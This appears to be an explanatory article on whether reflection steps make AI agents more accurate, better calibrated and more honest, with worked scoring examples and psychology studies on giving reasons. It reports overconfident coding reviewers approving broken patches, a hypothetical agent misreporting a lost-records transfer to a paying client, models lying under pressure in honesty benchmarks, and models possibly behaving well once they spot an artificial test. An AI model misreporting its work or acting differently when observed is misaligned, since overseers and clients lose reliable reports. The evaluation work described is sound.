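# When Reflection Steps Make AI Agents Less Honest or Less Calibrated

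## What a reflection step is and why agents are given one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, usually with tools such as web search or a command line. A reflection step is any stage where the model writes further thoughts about a question, an answer or its own work before the system acts on it. The model may reason before it answers, look for faults in a draft, or judge a finished job. Designers add these steps mainly so that the agent gets more answers right. Experiments have had mixed results on whether the steps also keep the agent's stated confidence accurate and its statements honest.

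Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in a login service. Before the work starts, she asks a second agent, built on the same model, how likely the first is to succeed, and it estimates 72%. Partway through the work, another agent estimates 78%. A reviewer then reads the finished patch, calls it a correct and complete fix, and estimates 92%. A last reviewer, instructed to look for problems, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. Estimates rose during the work in this example, whereas they mostly fell across the study's 100 tasks, but the overconfidence was typical. Reviewers built on GPT-5.2 Codex gave patches a 73% chance of success on average, and 35% of the patches worked.

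Each assessor in that story wrote out its grounds, and the grounds read well.

### The kinds of reflection step, in the order an agent meets them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is from all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each sentence it writes therefore becomes input to the next, alongside the user's question. This is why reasoning written before an answer, also called a chain of thought, can change the answer.

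In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After seeing example questions with only the answers, the model replied 27. After seeing examples with worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and replied 9. On a set of school word problems, examples with worked steps more than doubled the scores of the largest models. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra computation without content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. In both cases it scored about as well as it did with no reasoning, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer.

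The same dependence carries errors forward. *Chartography* (2026) tests how well models read professional charts and reviews their written reasoning. It found that in longer reasoning, models often kept a misread value and worked out its consequences, when a second look at the chart would have caught the error.

In 2022 people had to use examples to get models to write out their reasoning steps, but reasoning models learn to do this in training. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first version by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers in the right format. The model's reasoning grew longer and it began to check its own work, though nobody had shown it how to reason. It also suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from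 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on whether the model's confidence was accurate or whether its reasoning reported what really led to the answer.

Such reasoning is now standard. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes every frontier model as a reasoning model, and developers offer the reasoning budget (how much the model may or should write before answering) as a setting. Anthropic's documentation describes a scheme for Claude models called *adaptive thinking*, in which the model determines on each request whether to think and how much, and can think again after each tool result. An agent may well have a reflection step that its designer didn't ask for.

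An agent can also reason about its confidence. When the system asks for a probability, the model first writes about how hard the question is or where its answer might be wrong, then gives a number. The engineer's first request was of this kind. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can give well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions but mostly overstate their confidence when expressing it in words.

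*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is a self-critique method based on how people revise their writing. Someone might dash off "Send me the data ASAP", see that it sounds rude, and soften it. In the method, a single model writes an answer, gives specific, actionable feedback on it when prompted, and then revises the answer using that feedback. The cycle runs up to four times, or stops earlier if the model finds nothing left to improve. It needs no further training and no outside judge.

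Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. It was largest on tasks where quality is a matter of preference, such as replying in a conversation. On school mathematics, GPT-4's score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the critic missed errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain exceeded five percentage points.

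Post-task review happens after the work is finished. The reviewer judges whether the task succeeded, and somebody acts on that judgment. Kaddour and colleagues point out that an operator with well-calibrated reviewers could automatically accept the high-scoring patches and send the rest to a person. With reviewers like the one that gave 92%, this arrangement lets broken code through.

The last kind is stored reflection, in which an agent writes a lesson after a failed attempt and reads it on the next one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of ordinary trial and error, which is that a learner that sees only "fail" learns almost nothing about which of its thirty actions was the mistake. In the paper's design, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into plain-language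 advice. The actor reads the last one to three pieces of advice when it tries again, and the model's weights don't change.

An agent in a simulated household had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for the lamp, and failed. It then wrote itself a note saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have found the lamp first. It succeeded on the second attempt. An agent using such notes completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated trials. The score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, rose from 80% to 91% with such notes.

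*Reflexion* also tested parts of the design separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The plain model solved 60% and the full system 68%. When the researchers kept the written lessons but removed the tests that the agent wrote and ran on its own code, the score dropped to 52%, because the agent could no longer tell working programs from broken ones and made harmful edits. With tests but no written lessons, the score was 60%, so the lessons did help when they were based on accurate feedback. But on MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and the full system did slightly worse than the plain model.

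### What the extra writing gains

The strongest evidence for reflection comes from mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares one model with its thinking mode off and at maximum. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, the model's score rose from 31.7% to 95.2%, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench it rose from 56.8% to 93.5%. These gaps slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because the non-thinking mode had a far smaller limit on the text it could handle. Its mathematics prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the mathematics scores compare short reasoning with long reasoning. On SWE-Pro, where an agent repairs real software with tools, the gain was 3.3 points.

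Outside these fields, the benefit of reasoning has changed as models have. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered results from 110 papers that compared prompted reasoning with direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Models trained to reason can gain more. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a rise from 45.0% to 57.9% on a test of plain factual questions. But the gain varies widely between models. On actuarial questions, *ActuBench* (2026) found an average gain of about three and a half points across six models, but one rose from 85% to 98% and another lost two points.

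More reasoning usually improves accuracy but produces longer output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort setting. According to the figures in *Exstill*, raising that setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and made its output about two and a half times as long.

Whether reflection improves an agent's answers depends heavily on what information the agent has when it reflects. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested eight kinds of self-reflection on nine models and found that every kind helped every model. But the agents retried only the questions they had got wrong, so their scores could not fall, and they saw the correct answer while writing their reflections (the researchers then blacked it out of the text). *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*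 (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) removed all outside feedback. Reflection then improved ChatGPT's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but cut its accuracy from about 80% to 76% on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents.

### Accuracy, calibration, honesty and faithful reasoning

All of these gains are in accuracy, meaning the share of answers that are right or the quality of the work. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. If an agent is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of right answers. The reviewers whose confidence averaged 73%, with a success rate of 35%, were overconfident by 38 percentage points.

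Here, honesty means saying what one's best estimate supports, including saying when one doesn't know. An honest answer can still be wrong. Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Rationalization justifies an answer without mentioning what determined it. Reasoning that is easy to read may still be unfaithful. When Wei and colleagues presented the method, they noted that it was still an open question which computations support a model's answer.

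Any of the four can fail while the other three hold. In a hypothetical example, an agent judges each of 100 patches sound or faulty and reports the same confidence in every verdict.

| What fails | Verdicts right, of 100 | Agent's own estimate | Stated confidence | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55 | 55% | 55% | Gives the real grounds |
| Calibration | 90 | 99% | 99% | Gives the real grounds |
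| Honesty | 90 | 99% | 90% | Gives the real grounds, including an instruction to sound modest |
| Faithful reasoning | 90 | 90% | 90% | Cites the logic of the code, when comments claiming "tests pass" settled the verdicts |

In the honesty row, the dishonest number happens to be the accurate one. Honesty and calibration are separate because a reflection step that teaches an agent to report lower numbers than it believes could fix its calibration without making it more honest.

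The table leaves out discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The four imaginary agents have none, since each gives the same number every time. An operator who can check only ten patches can't use the agents' stated confidence to choose which ten. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which calls this property metacognitive sensitivity, stresses that a model can have plenty of it and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. A reflection step that lowers every estimate by 20 points may greatly improve calibration without improving discrimination.

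*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguished honest systems, which state only what they believe, from truthful ones, whose statements are true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They compared that belief with what the model said when it had an incentive to say otherwise. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest about them (−0.60). So we cannot assume that a step that makes an agent more knowledgeable also makes it more honest.

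Besides accuracy, someone deciding whether to add a reflection step needs to know whether it makes the agent's confidence better match its success rate, and whether it makes the agent say what its own estimate supports. A record of stated confidence and outcomes can answer the first question. The second also requires inferring the agent's own estimate, which nobody can observe directly.

One common way to test whether a model's wording matches its confidence is to ask it the same question many times. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats a model as confident in an answer if its repeated answers do not contradict one another, then checks whether the wording is equally firm. A model scores badly if it gives a different birth year each time without expressing doubt. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match, so their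 wording follows their confidence only weakly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to each step of a chain of thought, because confidence can shift several times before the final answer.

The literature often calls this match "faithful calibration". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains that this measure compares a model's words with the model's own confidence, while ordinary calibration compares confidence with the facts. The name is therefore confusing, since the match is not calibration in the usual sense, and it is not faithful reasoning either. A model that makes the same mistake every time, and states it firmly every time, is faithfully calibrated even though it is poorly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

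## How to test whether a reflection step helps

The basic test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the reflection step, and check its stated confidence against the actual outcomes each time. Designers usually have to run this test themselves, because model developers seldom publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

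### Running the comparison

The two versions of the agent being compared should differ only in the reflection step. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, came close to this by giving Qwen3 the same questions and instructions with its thinking mode switched on and off. Most of their other comparisons paired a reasoning model with a separately trained one, so the training differed as well as the thinking. Some of the reasoning models also skipped the instruction to assess their own confidence, so the researchers ran them a second time to get an assessment. They tried a two-round version on the non-reasoning models too, to check that the extra round did not explain the results.

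If the reflection step only judges finished work, the versions of the agent with and without it can judge the same work. But if the step can change the work, each version needs its own record of successes and failures.

The designer also has to ask both versions of the agent for their confidence at the same stage. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning from confidence after answering, because they estimate different things. Suppose a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, the best estimate is 60%. Once the model has an answer, the best estimate is close to 100% if the answer is right and close to 0% if it is wrong, provided the model can tell. A designer who asks one version before it reasons and the other after it answers can't separate the effect of the reflection step from the effect of having an answer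 to look at.

The way a test asks for confidence also affects the result. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked small models for their confidence in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chose between answering and passing, where a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost two. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those same questions. Under that scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that acted on a stated confidence of 90 would always answer.

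These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. Yoon's group tried several prompts on models of about 32 billion parameters, and the overall comparison came out the same way each time. It is still safest to choose one wording in advance, use it in both versions, and repeat the test with a second wording if there is time.

The next step is to measure outcomes using something other than the agent's opinion, such as hidden software tests or an answer key. Automatic graders also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 grades by hand and found five errors, all of them correct mathematics answers marked wrong because of their formatting. Such errors make an agent look more overconfident than it is.

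A test of a reflection step needs to count refusals and hedged answers separately from other answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models only on questions where every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of 230 logic questions from a law school admission test. It also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". These exclusions keep a comparison between models tidy, but they would be a poor choice for testing a reflection step, since the step may change how often the agent admits that it doesn't know.

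The choice of tasks can determine the result. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supply the real probability. With a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The same models were badly overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed less than the difficulty did.

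A test of a reflection step needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, because a test on easy tasks alone can miss overconfidence. An agent that always states 95% confidence looks perfectly calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 95% of the time, but it is overconfident by 65 points on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time. The test should also include easy tasks if the agent will meet them in use, because a reflection step that lowers every estimate may improve calibration on hard tasks and worsen it on easy ones.

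### Three ways to score the estimates

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The designer sorts the estimates into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, the gap is the difference between average stated confidence and the share of successes. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, it is

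ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of estimates in bin m, N is the total, accₘ is the share of successes in the bin and confₘ is the average confidence there. Lower is better.

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it is the same for an agent that is 20 points overconfident and one that is 20 points underconfident. Michael's group therefore reports overconfidence next to it. ECE also depends on the bins. One confidence measure in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. The most serious weakness is that an agent can score perfectly while telling the user nothing about individual tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model that always reports its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. A model doesn't need to know its accuracy to get a low ECE on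 easy tasks, where *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence makes ECE deceptively low.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between each estimate and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability for task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is again better. An agent that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

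The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best policy is to report one's true estimate. Suppose an agent's real chance of success is q and it reports p. Its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which works out to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The agent controls only the first part, and that part is smallest when p equals q. (Some developers use such rules as rewards in training for the same reason.)

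The second part, q(1 − q), makes Brier scores from different sets of tasks hard to compare. An agent that always reports the correct average success rate scores 0.21 when 30% of tasks succeed and 0.09 when 90% do, though its reports are equally uninformative in both cases. A single Brier score also combines calibration and discrimination, so the designer can't tell from it which has changed.

Discrimination has its own measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the agent gave the success the higher estimate, with ties counting as half:

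AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the estimate for the success and p⁻ the estimate for the failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the estimates matters, so lowering every estimate by 20 points leaves AUROC exactly the same.

Clues that won't exist in real use can also raise AUROC. On multiple-choice questions, Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to say 95% when their worked answer was among the options. When it wasn't, they tended to choose the closest option and say 85%. This raised their AUROC, but an agent writing a patch has no list of options to check against.

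### Lowering every estimate versus adding information

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and 30 succeed. Without reflection, it reports 75% confidence of success on every task. With reflection step A, it reports 55% on every task. With reflection step B, it reports 80% on 40 tasks, of which 24 succeed, and 40% on the other 60, of which 6 succeed.

| Version | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score after correction |
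|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 75% on all 100 | 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Step A | 55% on all 100 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Step B | 80% on 40, 40% on 60 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Steps A and B look about equally good by ECE. Step A is overconfident by 25 points everywhere. Step B is overconfident by 20 points on 40 tasks (80% stated confidence, 60% success rate) and by 30 points on 60 tasks (40% stated confidence, 10% success rate), which averages to 26 points.

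AUROC distinguishes step A from step B. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher estimate, counting ties as half. The 30 successes and 70 failures form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. With step A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. With step B, the success has the higher estimate in 24 × 54 = 1,296 pairs, and 708 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 1,650 / 2,100, or about 0.79.

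The last column of the table shows the Brier score after each stated confidence level is replaced with the success rate observed at that level. Step A's 55% becomes 30% on every task, and its score falls to 0.21. The agent without a reflection step gets the same score, since its 75% also becomes 30%. Step B's 80% becomes 60%, its 40% becomes 10%, and its score falls to 0.15.

Only step B gives an operator new information about individual tasks. If the operator accepts the 40 results that step B rated highest, 24 of them work. Step A gives no basis for choosing, and 40 results picked at random would include about 12 that work.

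In real data, the confidence signal with the lower ECE can be the less useful one. Ghosh's group compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions where 28% of the answers were right. After calibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it stayed close to the overall success rate on nearly every question. Agreement was about twice as good at sorting right answers from wrong ones, and it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

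Researchers disagree about how much weight calibration measures deserve. Ferrer (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argues for judging probabilities with proper scoring rules and giving calibration measures no role. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result, and consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. How much calibration matters for a reflection step depends largely on who reads the estimates. A user who sees "80%" needs that number to be right. If an engineer can correct the numbers first, a step that improves discrimination is more useful, because the correction can't improve discrimination.

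### Comparing the step with a simple correction

The standard correction of this kind is *Platt scaling*. It takes two parameters and no further thought from the agent. First convert each stated probability p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The corrected probability is then

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The parameter b moves all the estimates up or down, and a spreads them out or squeezes them together. The designer fits both on held-out data, meaning tasks with known outcomes that play no part in the final test. (A stated 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so it has to move slightly inwards first.)

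In the example, suppose the held-out tasks have the same success rates as the test tasks. For the agent without a step, Platt scaling turns every 75% into 30%. For step B, it turns 80% into 60% and 40% into 10%, with *a* ≈ 1.45 and *b* ≈ −1.61. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the estimates stays the same, and so does AUROC.

Designers should compare a reflection step that only lowers estimates with Platt scaling alone. Step A makes the agent write more on every task and reaches a Brier score of 0.2725, while Platt scaling without the step reaches 0.21 with almost no extra computation. Kaddour and colleagues made this comparison for a review step that tells a coding agent to look for bugs. For a fair comparison, designers should apply Platt scaling to the agent both with and without the step. Otherwise they would reject Step B, the one step that adds information, because its uncorrected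 score of 0.22 is slightly worse than the 0.21 of the corrected agent without a step.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data used to fit Platt scaling comes from the same distribution as the later tasks. Since overconfidence varies with difficulty, a correction fitted on hard tasks will push estimates on easy tasks too low. A team with no record of outcomes can't fit the correction, and may have to settle for a step that makes the agent generally more cautious. The correction also changes only the confidence estimate, so if the agent writes that its patch is "a complete fix", the user will still see that claim.

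### How many tasks are enough

A test on 100 tasks leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 30 succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 21% to 39%. Step B's AUROC of 0.79 has an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.87, which is entirely above 0.5, but many real differences are much smaller than the gap between 0.79 and 0.5. On the 100 coding tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, one model's AUROC was 0.62 when it judged a task beforehand and 0.58 when it reviewed the result. The intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70, so 100 tasks were too few to tell which is better. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks.

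Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated agent reports 50% confidence on each of ten tasks, the success rate in that bin will differ from 50% by an average of about 12 points by chance. Finer bins make this worse because each one holds fewer tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks lets the designer compare them task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing these question-level differences. In the example, step B's Brier score is better than step A's by 0.0525, and the task-by-task differences give an interval of about 0.02 to 0.09.

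Agents behave differently from run to run, so it is worth running each task several times. But ten runs each of ten tasks are not as good as one run each of 100 tasks. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times the size of those that people usually report. One remedy is to resample whole tasks. This means drawing tasks at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and keeping all runs of a task together. The next step is to recompute the difference between versions and repeat the process with thousands of new samples. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval.

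*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The equivalent check for a reflection step is to run the agent twice without it. If those two runs differ as much as the runs with and without the step, the test has not detected an effect of the step.

### Testing honesty separately

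These scores don't measure whether an agent reports its own estimate. Honesty tests examine this by comparing its answers about the same fact in two settings, one neutral and one where a false answer would be convenient.

The MASK benchmark follows this design. Ren and colleagues asked each neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions to check whether the model's answers were consistent. A second model identified the answer each response committed to, and a program compared them. An item counted as "no belief" if the neutral answers conflicted, and as evasion if the model avoided committing to an answer under pressure. On 150 hand-labelled items, the automatic labels agreed with the human ones 86.4% of the time.

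To test a reflection step, a designer needs to compare the agent's answers with and without it, both when the question is neutral and when the agent has a reason to misreport. Suppose an agent moves a client's 1,000 records to a new database and loses 20. Without reflection, it says that all 1,000 arrived, both when asked neutrally and in a report to the client, who pays only for a complete transfer. With reflection, it notices the loss and says 980 when asked neutrally, but still writes 1,000 in the report. The step has made the agent more accurate but less honest, because it now reports a number it knows is wrong. Comparing only the two reports would show no change.

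The MASK honesty score is the share of items without a lie, so it rises when a model evades instead of lying. A reflection step could easily cause this change, so it is better to report honest answers, evasions and lies separately.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) tests how reasoning affects a model's choice between honesty and deception. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model either chooses at once or first deliberates for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Varying the amount of reasoning and the size of the raise shows whether more reasoning has a larger effect, and whether the effect holds when more money is at stake. The researchers also reworded the dilemmas, varied the order of the options and sampled several lines of reasoning for each, to see how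 easily the choice changed. However, the test measures whether the model recommends deception to somebody else, and a model could give honest advice but still misreport its own work.

### What honesty tests cannot establish about belief

All these tests infer a model's belief from its answers. Consistent answers to neutral questions are good evidence of what a model will say when nothing is at stake, but nobody has checked them against a directly observed belief. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (*Confidently Deceptive*, 2026) ask models how likely their own answers are to be true, but acknowledge that these reports do not directly establish an internal belief.

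*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises two further problems. The first is role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the scene like a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as a lie, though an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool anyone. The second problem is that larger and newer models, when asked directly, mostly judged MASK prompts unlikely to occur in real use.

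The other problem is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith's group told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence about the fact in question.

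The two groups also interpret similar evidence differently. Ren's group asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. They take this as a sign that the test detects lying. Smith and colleagues found that models nearly always drop their MASK character when told to stop role-playing, and take this as a hint that the model was acting all along. Both findings suggest that the model still had the true answer available, but they don't show whether it meant to deceive.

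The difference may hardly matter to an operator who receives a false status report. It matters more for predicting what a reflection step will do in real use, because a model with room to think may work out that the scenario is artificial and behave well for that reason. This is less likely if the scenarios are built from the agent's past jobs, with its usual instructions and tools.

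## Asking for reasons before a judgement

The simplest reflection step is to ask an agent for reasons before it makes a judgement. For example, an agent might list the strengths and weaknesses of two drafts before picking the better one. Psychologists have asked people to do the same for decades, and on some tasks the people who gave reasons judged worse than those who simply answered. Giving reasons also worsens language models' judgements on some of those tasks, but not all.

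### Jam, college courses and posters

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two experiments. In the first, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each one. The jams spanned a *Consumer Reports* ranking of 45 brands, which was based on the ratings of seven trained tasters, according to the science-video publisher JoVE. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while a control group wrote about why they had chosen their major.

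The researchers then correlated the students' rankings with the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.55 for students who rated without giving reasons and 0.11 for those who gave reasons, according to the psychologists Newell and Shanks in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, some evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both introspection groups made choices that agreed less with students' evaluations of the courses, which served as expert opinion, than the control group did. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes pulls judgements towards the middle, so the options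 look more alike. A prompt that has an agent score each option on a dozen criteria resembles the attribute exercise more than the request for reasons.

Someone who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and instead measured how satisfied participants were with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All 43 rated the posters and were then unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home. An experimenter phoned them an average of 25 days later to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep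 it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the two paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took a painting home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Later satisfaction (standardised, 0 is average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The women who had given reasons initially liked their chosen poster as much as the others liked theirs. The difference in satisfaction appeared only later. It was statistically significant, but it comes from only the 40 women the experimenter could reach.

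### How listing reasons can change a judgement

Wilson and colleagues propose that a person's first reaction to a painting combines many features, with weights the person can't fully report. In their account, when someone asks the person to explain the reaction, the person names features that come to mind easily and sound like plausible reasons. If these reasons imply a different attitude from the first reaction, the person adopts that attitude and chooses accordingly. Over the following weeks, the reasons fade, the original weights return, and the person regrets the choice.

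A hypothetical example shows how changing the weight given to each feature can reverse a preference. Suppose someone judges posters by atmosphere, colours and subject, each out of 10. A Monet haystack scores 9, 4 and 3, and a cat photograph scores 3, 6 and 8. When not asked for reasons, the person puts 80% of the weight on atmosphere and 10% on each of the others, so the Monet gets 7.9 and the cat 3.8. Atmosphere is hard to describe, so after writing reasons the person gives it only 20% and the other two 40% each. Now the Monet gets 4.6 and the cat 6.2. The preference has reversed even though the person still scores each feature the same way and all the reasons they wrote are true.

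The women's reasons fit this account. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although women who wrote no reasons hardly ever wanted a humorous poster. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also correlated strongly with her ratings (0.93 on average). That correlation alone can't show that the reasons caused the ratings, since people may write reasons to suit what they already feel. The stronger evidence is that women randomly assigned to write reasons preferred different posters from women who weren't.

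The later steps of the account have less support. The women who gave reasons and chose a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as the account predicts. But there were only six of them at the follow-up, and because they chose the poster themselves, they may already have differed from the other women.

Giving reasons seemed to affect people's ratings less when they knew more about art. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings at 5.56, against 7.39 for those who didn't. Among women who had taken more courses, those who gave reasons rated them at 6.50, against 6.25 for those who didn't. The researchers think that someone who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind first tend to support the same verdict. With so few participants, the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

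Giving reasons can also be harmless when the plausible reasons are few and probably the real ones, as in Wilson and colleagues' example of liking a can opener. Wrong reasons do no harm if they agree with the person's first reaction. People who focus on how they feel, without explaining it, do not change their attitudes in the same way.

In several earlier studies by Wilson's group, people who analysed their reasons were no less confident in their preferences than people who hadn't. If analysing reasons makes judgements worse without lowering confidence, it increases overconfidence. But confidence in a preference is not a stated probability of being right, so this is only a hint of what might happen to an agent's estimates.

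### Objections to the jam study

Newell and Shanks think the popular lesson of the jam study, that too much thinking is bad, goes far beyond its evidence. They point out that the students' ratings agreed closely with their written reasons, and suspect that some students were trying to look consistent. To guard against this, the experimenter in the poster study told the women that nobody would collect their reasons, threw the sheets away before the ratings began, and left the room while the women rated. A teaching guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describes similar precautions in the jam experiment. But people may still want to agree with what they have just written, even if nobody else will read it.

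Their other objection is that students may have mixed up the tastes and relied on whatever was easiest to recall, because most of them tasted all five jams before writing about any. In an early version, participants wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but there were only five participants, too few to settle the matter. Memory doesn't explain the poster result well, though, because those women wrote with the posters in front of them.

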